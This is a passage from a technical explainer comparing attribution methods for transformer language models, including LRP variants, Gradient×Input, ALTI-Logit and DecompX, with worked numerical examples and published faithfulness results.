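LRP looks like an alternative to backpropagation, but for a linear layer the two are the same calculation. Arras and colleagues prove this for the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=0$. Assume that the relevance of each output is already its Gradient×Input score:

$$R_j=z_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient at an input is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}.$$

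Multiplying by $z_i$, and replacing $\partial f/\partial z_j$ by $R_j/z_j$, gives

$$z_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}=\sum_j\frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j ,$$

and the right-hand side is the epsilon rule. The assumption holds at the output, where the gradient of the logit with respect to itself is 1 and its relevance is the logit. Step by step, it then holds for every linear layer below. In the neuron with inputs 3 and 2, the gradient at the output is $2.5/5=0.5$. The gradients at the inputs are $0.5\times2=1$ and $0.5\times(-1)=-0.5$, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and −1 again.

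The other rules need a small change to the model's code. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, has an operation called detach. It leaves a number as it is in the forward pass but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. If square brackets mark a detached quantity, the identity rule for an activation $g$ follows from computing

$$\hat z_j=z_i\left[\frac{g(z_i)}{z_i}\right].$$

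The output is still $g(z_i)$, but the gradient now contains the ratio $g(z_i)/z_i$ instead of the slope $g'(z_i)$. Multiplying the gradient by $z_i$ gives the full relevance of the output.

For the halving rule, the code replaces a product by

$$\hat z=\tfrac12\,a\,v+\left[\tfrac12\,a\,v\right].$$

The value of the product is unchanged, but only half of it responds to changes in $a$ or $v$, so each factor gets half the relevance. Arras and colleagues also show that the softmax rule is already Gradient×Input, so it needs no change. The two LRP variants and the ordinary gradient differ as follows.

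| Operation | Gradient×Input | Fixed-attention LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Activation | slope | ratio of output to input, held constant | ratio of output to input, held constant |
| Normalisation | full gradient | divisor held constant | divisor held constant |
| Weight times value | full gradient to both | weight held constant | half to each |
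| Softmax | full gradient | receives no relevance | full gradient |
| Query times key | full gradient to both | receives no relevance | half to each |

LRP and Gradient×Input can thus disagree only because of the factors that LRP holds constant or halves. In the attention example, which has no activation or normalisation, the whole disagreement comes from the last three rows of the table:

| Method | "report" | "Impressionists" | Sum |
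|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-attention LRP | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.91 | −0.09 | 1.82 |
| Gradient×Input | 4.65 | 0.65 | 5.30 |

Gradient×Input counts the attention weights and the values in full, and also the query and the keys. The query's 1.65 makes the score of "Impressionists" positive, although the word's value vector pushed toward "have". Activations can cause similar reversals. GELU, the activation in GPT-2, outputs about −0.16 for an input of −1. Gradient×Input uses the slope there, about −0.08, while LRP uses the ratio of output to input, 0.16, so the two methods give the neuron relevance of opposite signs.

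The proof also shows that fixed-attention LRP describes a frozen version of the model, in which attention weights, divisors, activation ratios and any gates keep their values for this prompt. The frozen model is a linear function of the embeddings plus a constant. Gradient×Input divides a linear function correctly, so fixed-attention LRP is exact for the frozen model. The frozen model gives the same logit as the real one on this prompt, but the two can differ widely on other prompts, so fixed-attention LRP scores do not predict the effect of removing a word. AttnLRP has no such frozen model, because its softmax still depends on the attention scores.

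Papers sometimes use "LRP" for different sets of changes. Ali and colleagues held attention weights and divisors constant but used the ordinary gradient for the activations, while Arras and colleagues also applied the identity rule to the activations. Two results labelled LRP may therefore come from different rules in the MLP blocks. Some later work also treats the input differently. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues for attributing relevance to positions as well as tokens.

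The gradient form is simpler to program and faster than explicit rules. Achtibat and colleagues' LXT toolbox computes relevance explicitly at each layer. Arras and colleagues ran AttnLRP in both forms on the first 1,000 sentences of their agreement benchmark, using two types of GPU. The gradient form's median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base, a model that reads text in both directions, and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B. The gradient form also avoids division in linear layers, so it needs no stabiliser there. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the gradient form outside language, to estimate which earlier measurements drive a transformer's forecasts.

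### Rules for operations instead of modules

Both forms of LRP require someone to find where the rules apply in each model's code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report in *Always Keep Your Promises* that LXT needs a modified copy of every architecture it supports, and that it supports only a handful of families, such as Llama, Qwen and GPT-2. Their own program, DynamicLRP, attaches the rules to elementary operations such as multiplication, addition and softmax. PyTorch already records every operation of a forward pass in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows this graph backwards and applies a rule at each step, without changing the model.

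This graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of $a+b$ with respect to each term is 1, so PyTorch doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs their values to divide relevance between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that did store its values. It uses these to recompute $a$ and $b$, then propagates the relevance it had deferred. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the extra computation grows no faster with network size than an ordinary backward pass does.

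With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps (99.92%) in the computation graphs of 15 models, including GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, a speech recogniser and Mamba, a language model without attention. A step counts as covered if a rule exists for it, whether or not the resulting scores are good. Lee and Millan Arias tested the scores on only four models, two for images and two for answering questions about a text. On Flan-T5-large, with AttnLRP's rules, the highest-scored token lay inside the correct answer in 95.06% of cases. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score in a test that hides parts of the picture. It was faster than AttnLRP, at 9.74 images per second against 6.02, but used more memory, at 1.6 gigabytes against 0.96. For this test, Lee and Millan Arias had set DynamicLRP to skip the softmax and send relevance only through the values.

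Even with a program that works on every architecture, someone still has to choose the rules. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to absolute values, so larger terms get more regardless of sign. Applied to the one-layer model with contributions of 0.2, 2.1 and −0.8, this gives about 0.10, 1.02 and 0.39. The total is still 1.5, but the MLP block, which lowered the logit, gets positive relevance, whereas the epsilon rule would have given it −0.8.

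## ALTI-Logit: adding up what each token writes into the logit

ALTI-Logit, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, starts with the additions that produced the logit, whereas LRP divides the finished logit. Each attention block adds an amount, possibly negative, to the logit of "has". ALTI-Logit divides this amount among the positions that the block read from, then divides each position's share among the words whose content it holds. Each word gets a score for every layer, and its attribution is the sum of those scores.

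The method's main attraction is this layer-by-layer record. Suppose "report" has a total score of 1 for "has" over "have". Many layers may each have added a little, or one layer may have added 5 and the next subtracted 4. Someone debugging the model would want to know which, because in the second case one layer cancels most of what another added. LRP also gives scores at any layer, but its score for a vector in layer 3 includes the effects of everything later layers do with that vector. An ALTI-Logit score for layer 3 includes only what attention in that layer wrote directly into the logit. ALTI-Logit also describes the model's ordinary run, whereas removing a word or a head can change how the model behaves.

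An entry's layer is the layer that wrote the information into the logit, which may be many layers after the one that computed it. If layer 2 copies the grammatical number of "report" to the position of "the", and layer 10 reads it from there, the credit appears in layer 10.

### Splitting an attention block's output by position

The derivation first holds the normalisation divisor constant, as LRP does, so normalising a vector $x$ gives $xL+\beta$, where $\beta$ is the learned shift and the matrix $L$ combines the other steps. In head $h$, the value vector at position $j$ is then $(x_jL+\beta)W_V^h+b_V^h$, where $W_V^h$ and $b_V^h$ are a learned matrix and bias. The head multiplies this vector by the attention weight $\alpha^h_{t,j}$ and by its output matrix $W_O^h$.

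The block adds up the results over all heads and positions. Adding over the heads first leaves one vector for each position:

$$a_t=\sum_{j\le t}T_{t,j}(x_j)+b_O,\qquad T_{t,j}(x_j)=\sum_h\alpha^h_{t,j}\left(x_jLW_V^hW_O^h+\theta^h\right).$$

Here $b_O$ is the block's output bias, and $\theta^h=(\beta W_V^h+b_V^h)W_O^h$ collects the biases inside the head. The transformed vector $T_{t,j}(x_j)$ is everything that the block at position $t$ takes from position $j$. Its dot product with the output embedding of a candidate word $w$ is the amount that position $j$ adds to that word's logit in layer $l$:

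$$u^l_j(w)=T^l_{t,j}(x^{l-1}_j)\cdot U_w .$$

These updates are exact for this prompt, given the fixed divisors. Leaving out the sum over heads gives a separate update for each head. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a user can list the direct additions of all 144 heads and see which position each addition came from.

The biases cause a small distortion. A head's attention weights sum to one, so $\theta^h$ adds the same amount to the logit of "has" on every prompt. The formula divides this constant among the positions in proportion to their attention weights, so a position can get credit for an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. LRP would attribute that amount to the bias instead.

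### The Logit explanation

The updates belong to positions, and a user wants scores for words. The simplest step from one to the other is to assume that each position holds only its own word throughout the model. The score of word $s$ is then the sum of the updates from its position:

$$R_s=\sum_{l=1}^{L}u^l_s(w).$$

Ferrando and colleagues call this the Logit explanation. The assumption is safe only in the first layer. If layer 2 has copied the grammatical number of "report" to the position of "the", and layer 10 reads it from there, the Logit explanation credits "the" instead of "report".

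### Measuring how words mix

ALTI-Logit replaces this assumption with an estimate of what each position contains, which it gets from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI as a standalone attribution method. It builds on attention rollout, a 2020 method that treats every vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors one layer below and multiplies the weights across layers. ALTI measures these weights, whereas rollout takes them from the attention weights and assumes that half of every vector comes from its own position through the residual stream.

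Let $y_i$ be the vector at position $i$ after the attention block has added its output. It is again a sum of transformed vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each position, and the one for position $i$ itself includes what was already in the residual stream. ALTI measures how far each transformed vector is from the result, adding up the absolute differences between their entries:

$$d_{i,j}=\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1 .$$

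It then turns the distances into shares:

$$c_{i,j}=\frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-d_{i,j})}{\sum_k\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-d_{i,k})} .$$

The norm $\|y_i\|_1$ is the distance from the zero vector to $y_i$. A transformed vector gets a share only if it is closer to $y_i$ than the zero vector is, and closer vectors get larger shares. The shares at each position are nonnegative and sum to one.

Making the shares proportional to the length of each transformed vector instead would cause two problems. Length ignores direction, so a long vector that points away from the result would count as a large contribution. Computing a length also squares each entry, so the few entries that tend to be far larger than the rest in these models would dominate.

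In the 2022 paper, Ferrando and colleagues compared shares based on length with shares based on distance. They deleted the words that each method ranked highest, up to half of a text, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film-review sentences with BERT, the average fall was 0.134 for length and 0.300 for distance when both used squared entries. Using absolute differences for distance raised its average to 0.317. The result supports ALTI as a ranking of words, but it does not establish that a share of 0.6 means a word supplied 60% of a vector, which no deletion test could easily show.

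The shares of one layer form a table $C^l$, with a row for each position and a column for each position it could have read from. Multiplying the tables gives the mixing matrix:

$$M^l=C^l\,C^{l-1}\cdots C^1 .$$

The entry $M^l_{j,s}$ is the share of word $s$ in the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$. The multiplication adds up all the routes by which the word could have reached that position. In "Once upon a", suppose "upon" makes up 0.8 of the vector at its own position and 0.4 of the vector at the position of "a" after the first layer. If the second layer then forms the vector at "a" from equal parts of these two, the share of "upon" in it is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4=0.6$.

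ALTI-Logit uses these shares to divide each update among the words:

$$R_s=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_j u^l_j(w)\,M^{l-1}_{j,s}.$$

The matrix $M^{l-1}$ describes the vectors as they enter layer $l$. Before the first layer, $M^0$ attributes each position's vector entirely to the word at that position. If the matrix stayed the same in every layer, the formula would reduce to the Logit explanation.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the formula with the prediction of "time" after "Once upon a". In one layer, the second position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and the third adds 4. "Upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third, so it receives

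$$10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$$

logits. The Logit explanation would give it 10, all from its own position. The other 8 logits go to the remaining words. A decoder reads only backwards, so the other half of the second position must come from "Once", which gets 5. The last 3 logits belong to "Once" and "a" in some proportion that the example leaves open.

Because the shares in each row sum to one, the word scores add up to attention's total contribution to the logit from the positions it attends to. The full logit also includes the output biases, the MLP outputs (which ALTI-Logit doesn't trace), and the embedding of the last word, which contributes directly. The embedding needs no tracing because it comes from a single word, but a user who wants the total to be right has to add it to that word's score or list it separately.

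### Where ALTI-Logit parts from fixed-attention LRP

ALTI-Logit and fixed-attention LRP both hold attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, they give the same scores for what attention adds, apart from the biases. In the earlier example of a head that reads from "report" and "Impressionists", ALTI-Logit's updates are 3 and −1, the same as the fixed-attention LRP scores. The mixing matrix changes nothing here because no earlier layer has mixed information between tokens.

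The methods can disagree once there is a second layer, as a small constructed example shows. Suppose a model has to continue the prompt "The key to the cabinets always" with "is" or "are". In the first layer, attention at the position of "cabinets" adds the transformed vectors for "key", $(6,4)$, and "cabinets", $(-2,6)$, to give $(4,10)$. The other words contribute nothing. In the second layer, a head at the last position reads only this sum and adds the first entry of this sum, 4, to the logit difference between "is" and "are". Nothing else affects the logit difference.

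Fixed-attention LRP divides the 4 among the tokens in proportion to what each contributed to the mixture's first entry. "Key" contributed 6 and "cabinets" contributed −2, so these are their scores.

ALTI has to reduce each transformed vector to a single share. The mixture has a norm of 14. The vector for "key" is $2+6=8$ away from it, and the vector for "cabinets" is $6+4=10$ away. Subtracting these distances from 14 leaves 6 and 4, and normalizing gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. ALTI-Logit multiplies each share by the update of 4, which gives 2.4 for "key" and 1.6 for "cabinets".

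The share for "cabinets" comes mostly from the second entry, which does not affect "is" or "are". Suppose another candidate word, "fits", gets its logit from this second entry, and the same head adds 10 to it. LRP divides the 10 into 4 and 6. ALTI-Logit applies the same shares as before and returns 6 and 4, so the two methods also disagree about which word mattered more.

| What the score explains | Method | "key" | "cabinets" | Sum |
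|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" over "are" | Fixed-attention LRP | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| "is" over "are" | ALTI-Logit | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Logit of "fits" | Fixed-attention LRP | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Logit of "fits" | ALTI-Logit | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Each pair of scores has the correct sum, but in the first comparison ALTI-Logit gives "cabinets" a positive score for "is", even though the word pushed the model towards "are". The sign of a score comes from the updates, which belong to positions, so every word with a share in one position gets the same sign there. A positive score therefore shows only that the word was present in vectors that mostly supported the prediction, and the word itself may have opposed it.

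ALTI's shares still have an advantage when large parts cancel. If the parts of the first entry had been 106 and −102, LRP's scores would have been those two numbers, and a reader might think that either word alone could change the prediction enormously. ALTI-Logit's scores for this update would stay between 0 and 4. They measure something more modest, roughly how much of each word a vector contains. But the signed parts are better for showing which word favoured "is", because they follow exactly from the model's arithmetic with its attention weights and divisors held constant.

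Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, raise the same objection to ALTI: a single share cannot record the many directions in which a transformed vector affects the output. DecompX instead keeps a separate vector for each input word at every position and passes them all forward through the layers, holding attention weights and divisors constant. It turns the vectors into numbers only at the end, one for each output class, so a word can count for one class and against another. Like LRP, it replaces each activation with its ratio of output to input. Apart from how it treats biases, DecompX is fixed-attention LRP computed forwards. The paper reports that, on sentence classifiers, DecompX consistently did better than ALTI and gradient-based methods in tests that remove words.

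*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar forward decomposition to Llama and other language models, with a different rule for MLPs. The paper tests the method on Llama-2-13b-chat with factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and with sentences about people giving things to one another. Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients or attention weights. The methods performed about equally when only the top-ranked tokens were kept. The comparison included neither LRP nor ALTI-Logit, so it is weak evidence on whether signed vectors improve on ALTI's shares.

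Better evidence comes from a translation experiment by Ferrando and colleagues. They trained a German-to-English transformer and tested how well different methods identified the German word each English word came from, using 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. One method ranked the German words by the distance between their transformed vectors and the attention output, much as ALTI does. Another ranked them by how much they added to the logit of the English word. In the best layer for each method, the alignment error rate was 38.8% for distances and 26.0% for logit updates, compared with 48.6% for raw attention weights. On a larger multilingual model, it was 36.4% for distances and 27.3% for logit updates. The logit updates, which are specific to the predicted word, were clearly better at finding its source. ALTI-Logit uses such a measure for its updates but not for its mixing matrix.

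### Finding the heads that move names

The record by layer and head is easiest to judge on a task already analysed by other means. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 logits on average.

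To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement affected only the head's direct route to the logits, which can pass through MLP blocks but not through other heads. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" then fell sharply, the head had been raising the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John".

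Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out in this way. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0. Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. In a further test, they fed the value of a name directly through each of these heads, and the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

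Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern with ALTI-Logit, without any intervention. They saw large updates from the indirect object in layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 Small. Their heatmaps number the layers from 1, so these are layers 9 and 10 in Wang and colleagues' numbering. Those layers contain all three name movers and one of the negative name movers. Ferrando and colleagues also examined individual heads on a sentence where the model had to choose between "Angie" and "Yvette". The indirect object raised the logit difference through the name movers and lowered it through the negative name movers, and a single total for the indirect object would have hidden these opposing effects.

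The agreement is encouraging but partly expected, because both analyses measure a head's direct effect on the logits and so should largely agree about heads that write a name there. For single heads, Ferrando and colleagues score positions and don't use the mixing matrix to trace those scores back to words. The result therefore supports the logit updates but doesn't test the tracing.

ALTI-Logit is less suited to the rest of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found another group of heads that steer the name movers away from "John" by changing their queries. This alters the name movers' attention weights, which ALTI-Logit holds constant, so it doesn't score the effect separately. But the intervention can understate a head's contribution. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers entirely, several backup heads took over, so the logit fell by less than the name movers had been adding.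 ALTI-Logit measures those additions in the undisturbed run.

The other tasks have no such independent analysis to compare with. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Ferrando and colleagues found large updates in layers 28, 35 and 40 on agreement sentences with a distracting noun. On the Wikipedia agreement sentences and the indirect-object task, the updates grew towards the last layers. They take this as a sign that the models make these predictions only after gathering enough context, but the late updates would look the same if earlier layers had computed the answer and later ones only passed it on.

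They also found that GPT-2 XL was much more likely to be wrong when the words that should decide the answer contributed little to the logit difference. This is partly because a smaller contribution directly lowers the logit difference, but the contributions still help with debugging. When the model chooses the wrong verb form, almost no contribution from the subject suggests that the model failed to use the subject, while a large contribution suggests that something else outweighed it.

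### Running ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit needs separate code for each type of model. The original implementation runs the model normally and stores the inputs and outputs of its layers. A custom second forward pass then combines these with the attention weights and the model's parameters. Arras and colleagues count this as two forward passes, against a forward and a backward pass for LRP, but the second differs from an ordinary pass because ALTI needs a separate transformed vector for every pair of positions that attention can connect to fill in the mixing matrix. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is about 500,000 vectors in each layer.

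Ferrando and colleagues applied the method to three families of decoders, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM. Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama, which required changes for RMSNorm and for an attention scheme in which several heads share the same keys and values. They did not adapt it to BERT, which they judged would require a substantial redesign, so their comparison has no ALTI-Logit scores for BERT models. BERT normalises the residual stream after each addition, so its final vector is not a plain sum of block outputs, and BERT also predicts masked words in the middle of a text. These differences are a problem for the logit updates rather than for ALTI itself, which the 2022 paper developed on BERT and similar models.

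ALTI-Logit's scores are also coarser than LRP's. Within the attention blocks, ALTI-Logit can score a token, a layer or a head, while LRP can also score single neurons. Ferrando and colleagues advise against treating ALTI-Logit as a definitive explanation of a prediction and recommend it as a debugging tool, for use alongside other methods.

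## Should attention weights be treated as fixed?

A word can affect a prediction through attention in two ways. It can supply content, which a head copies from the word's value vector, or it can change the queries and keys that determine where heads attend. Both happen when GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" supplies the name that the model predicts next. The second "John" mainly affects where heads attend. Wang and colleagues found heads that use it to shift the attention of the name movers, the heads that copy names to the output, away from "John".

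ALTI-Logit and fixed-attention LRP hold the attention weights constant, so they credit a token only for the content it supplies, not for its effect on those weights. AttnLRP and gradients add both effects together in a single score. Ignoring the effect on the weights leaves out part of the model's computation, but including it requires a way to pass credit back through the softmax, and a poor one could add more error than information.

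### One attention layer by every method

The following example is constructed and small enough to check by hand. A head at the last position reads from two tokens, a and b, and its output is the whole logit. Each token's embedding has just two entries, an attention score $c$ and a value $v$. (This amounts to fixing the query, so no credit goes to the reading position.) Token a has a score of $\ln 3\approx1.10$ and a value of 2. Token b has a score of 0 and a value of 4. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so

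$$f=0.75\times2+0.25\times4=2.5 .$$

Fixed-attention LRP scores each token by its term in this sum, 1.5 for a and 1.0 for b. ALTI-Logit gives the same scores because no earlier layer has mixed the tokens.

Gradients also take the attention scores into account. If $p_s$ is the weight on token $s$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_s}=p_s,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_s}=p_s\,(v_s-f).$$

Raising a token's attention score increases the head's output only if the token's value is above the current output. For token a, the gradient is $0.75\times(2-2.5)=-0.375$ with respect to the score and 0.75 with respect to the value. For token b, these gradients are 0.375 and 0.25. The L1 norms are therefore 1.125 for a and 0.625 for b. Gradient×Input assigns $-0.375\times1.10+0.75\times2=1.09$ to a and $0.375\times0+0.25\times4=1.00$ to b.

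AttnLRP halves the relevance at the product of attention weight and value and uses Gradient×Input for the softmax. Every path in this example passes through that product once, so AttnLRP's scores are half of Gradient×Input's, 0.54 and 0.50. In a full transformer, the two methods differ by more than a constant factor.

For leave-one-out, we mask one token and recompute the softmax without it. Masking a puts all the weight on b and gives an output of 4, while masking b gives an output of 2.

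| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit, fixed-attention LRP | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.09 | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| AttnLRP | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Gradient L1 norm | 1.125 | 0.625 | 1.75 |
| Leave-one-out | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

All the attribution methods rank token a first, yet removing a raises the output from 2.5 to 4. Attention weights sum to one, so removing a shifts its weight of 0.75 to b. The output loses the 1.5 that a contributed and gains 3 from b.

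The same thing happens in any head of this kind. When we mask token $s$, the remaining weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-p_s)$, and a little algebra gives

$$\text{LOO}_s=\frac{p_sv_s-p_sf}{1-p_s}.$$

The term $p_sv_s$ is the fixed-attention score, and $p_sf$ corrects for what the head would have attended to instead. If the head's average output $f$ is close to zero, as it might be when most of the words are neutral, the correction is small and the fixed-attention score is a good guide to leave-one-out. Here $f$ is 2.5 and the value of a is 2, so the correction for a is larger than its fixed-attention score.

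The numerator is also exactly the gradient at the attention score, so a gradient contains the information needed to get the sign right. Gradient×Input and AttnLRP obscure it in two ways. They add the content part, and they multiply the gradient by the attention score, whose absolute level means nothing to the softmax. Here, adding 1 to both attention scores is enough to reverse AttnLRP's ranking of a and b, from 0.54 and 0.50 to 0.36 and 0.69. The part of AttnLRP's score that comes from steering is

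$$\tfrac12\,c_s\,p_s(v_s-f)=\tfrac12\,c_s\,(1-p_s)\,\text{LOO}_s ,$$

which has the same sign as leave-one-out when the attention score is positive and the opposite sign when it is negative. So the example gives a reason to count steering, but also a reason to doubt AttnLRP's way of counting it.

Instead of masking a token, we could remove it by setting its value to zero and leaving the attention weights unchanged. The output then falls by 1.5 for a and 1.0 for b, which are the fixed-attention scores. Or we could set the token's whole embedding to zero, which also sets its attention score to zero and lowers the output by 0.5 for a and 1.0 for b. The drop in output from removing a is therefore −1.5, 1.5 or 0.5, depending on how we remove it. Any experiment that judges attribution methods by removing tokens has to choose one of these kinds of removal first.

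### The evidence for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues argue that holding the attention weights constant makes the scores less faithful to the model. They also argue that it leaves the query and key layers unexplained, which is hard to dispute.

The first point depends on experiments by Achtibat and colleagues, who in 2024 tested the methods on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 4,000 film reviews and 4,000 Wikipedia passages. They used the reviews for classification, training one extra layer on top of the model, and the passages for next-word prediction. They set token embeddings to zero one at a time, first from highest score to lowest and then in reverse, and recorded the logit at each step. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The test score is the area between the two curves.

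AttnLRP scored 2.50 on the reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for fixed-attention LRP. Gradient×Input scored 0.12 and 0.18, barely above random scores. Integrated Gradients scored 1.23 and 4.05, although Achtibat and colleagues used just 20 steps, which is probably too few for a model with normalisation layers. A version of attention rollout that multiplies the attention weights by their gradients came closest to AttnLRP on Wikipedia. It scored 9.79, higher than fixed-attention LRP, which also suggests that the weights' gradients carry useful information.

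They also ran a question-answering test, in which a method succeeds if its highest-scored token lies inside the correct answer in the passage. On Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP succeeded in 96% of cases and fixed-attention LRP in 50%. On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%.

Much of this lead has nothing to do with attention. Achtibat and colleagues started from fixed-attention LRP and switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

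| Rules | Llama 2, reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-attention LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP's rules in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% |
| Also in gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% |
| Also in expert routing | no such layer | no such layer | 96% |

The attention rules account for about half of the gain on Llama 2 and less than half on Mixtral. The rest comes from the treatment of the gates in the MLPs and, in Mixtral, of the softmax that decides which of several MLPs, called experts, process a token. Achtibat and colleagues held these factors constant too in the fixed-attention baseline, by analogy with the attention weights. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such layers. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Flan-T5-XL has neither gates nor experts, and the attention rules raised its success rate by only about four points.

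The question-answering test also provides little evidence about steering. It counts only the words of the answer as correct, and one would expect these words to supply content. It counts the words of the question as mistakes, though they presumably steer the model to the answer. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the model also relies on other words, and use the test only to identify a trend. In one of their examples, Mixtral is asked which country Normandy is in and answers "France". AttnLRP gives the highest score to "France" in the passage, and fixed-attention LRP gives it to "Normandy". If the two methods differed only in whether they credit steering, we would expect the reverse. But by the later layers every position holds a mixture of words, so relevance that passes through a value vector can end up on a word that a reader would regard as a cue.

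Achtibat and colleagues also don't always recommend the softmax rule. On image transformers, they improved both AttnLRP and the fixed-attention version with the gamma rule, after which AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the fixed-attention version 6.06 on a standard model. Because the gap was so small, they recommend skipping the softmax on such models when speed matters, and they add that this reduces noise from that layer.

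### Attributions that depend on the order of multiplication

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* disputes both the halving rule and the softmax rule. Its argument against the halving rule uses the function

$$y=x_1x_2x_3,\qquad x_1=2,\ x_2=3,\ x_3=4,$$

which has an output of 24. A program can compute this as $(x_1x_2)x_3$. The halving rule then gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which it splits into 6 and 6. Or the program can compute $x_1(x_2x_3)$, in which case $x_1$ gets the 12.

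| Computation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

This violates implementation invariance, since both programs compute the same function. The scores go wrong because the program applies a rule that is fair for two factors twice in a row. A product of three factors does have a natural division. The Shapley value with a baseline of zero gives each factor 8, and so does Integrated Gradients. AttnLRP's own rule for a product of $N$ factors would do the same if the program treated all three factors as one product.

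The researchers used linear attention, a variant without a softmax, to test whether this matters in a trained network. Its output is $QK^\top V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. Code can multiply $Q$ and $K^\top$ first, which produces attention weights, or $K^\top$ and $V$ first, which does not. The researchers built one network of each type to recognise handwritten digits. Both had the same learned weights, so their outputs were identical, with an accuracy of 85%.

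Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each gave identical scores for the two networks, whereas the AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. Although Integrated Gradients passed this test, its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with those of leave-one-out. The correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other.

The two networks have the same parameters and differ only in the order of two multiplications, which a programmer would normally choose for speed. Saying that we want to understand one network's inner workings is therefore a weak defence of LRP here.

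In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents regrouping them, and the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in GPT-2 or Llama. Grouping matters more for programs that attach rules to elementary operations, such as the absolute-value rule that Lee and Millan Arias suggest for additions. Suppose a network adds 5, −4 and 1 to get 2. If the code computes $(5-4)+1$, this rule gives the three terms relevances of about 0.56, 0.44 and 1. If it computes $5+(-4+1)$, they get 1.25, 0.6 and 0.15. The epsilon rule gives 5, −4 and 1 in both cases.

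Fixed-attention LRP avoids the halving rule, but it is not obviously invariant either. It holds the attention weights constant, and a program that multiplies $K^\top$ and $V$ first never computes any. The user would have to decide which quantities to hold constant instead. The researchers didn't run fixed-attention LRP on these networks, so we don't know how well its attributions correlate between the two.

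### Agreement with leave-one-out on BERT

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* bases its argument against the softmax rule on two BERT-base classifiers. One classifies the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), and the other classifies the sentiment of whole reviews (IMDB). For leave-one-out, the researchers masked one token at a time in the attention blocks and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. Masking a token redistributes its weight among the other tokens in every head, as in the example with a and b. For each text, the researchers correlated these changes with each method's scores, then averaged the correlations over the texts.

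They also removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, much as Achtibat and colleagues did. The removal score in the table is the result of removing the least relevant tokens first minus the result of removing the most relevant first, so higher is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-attention LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
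| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
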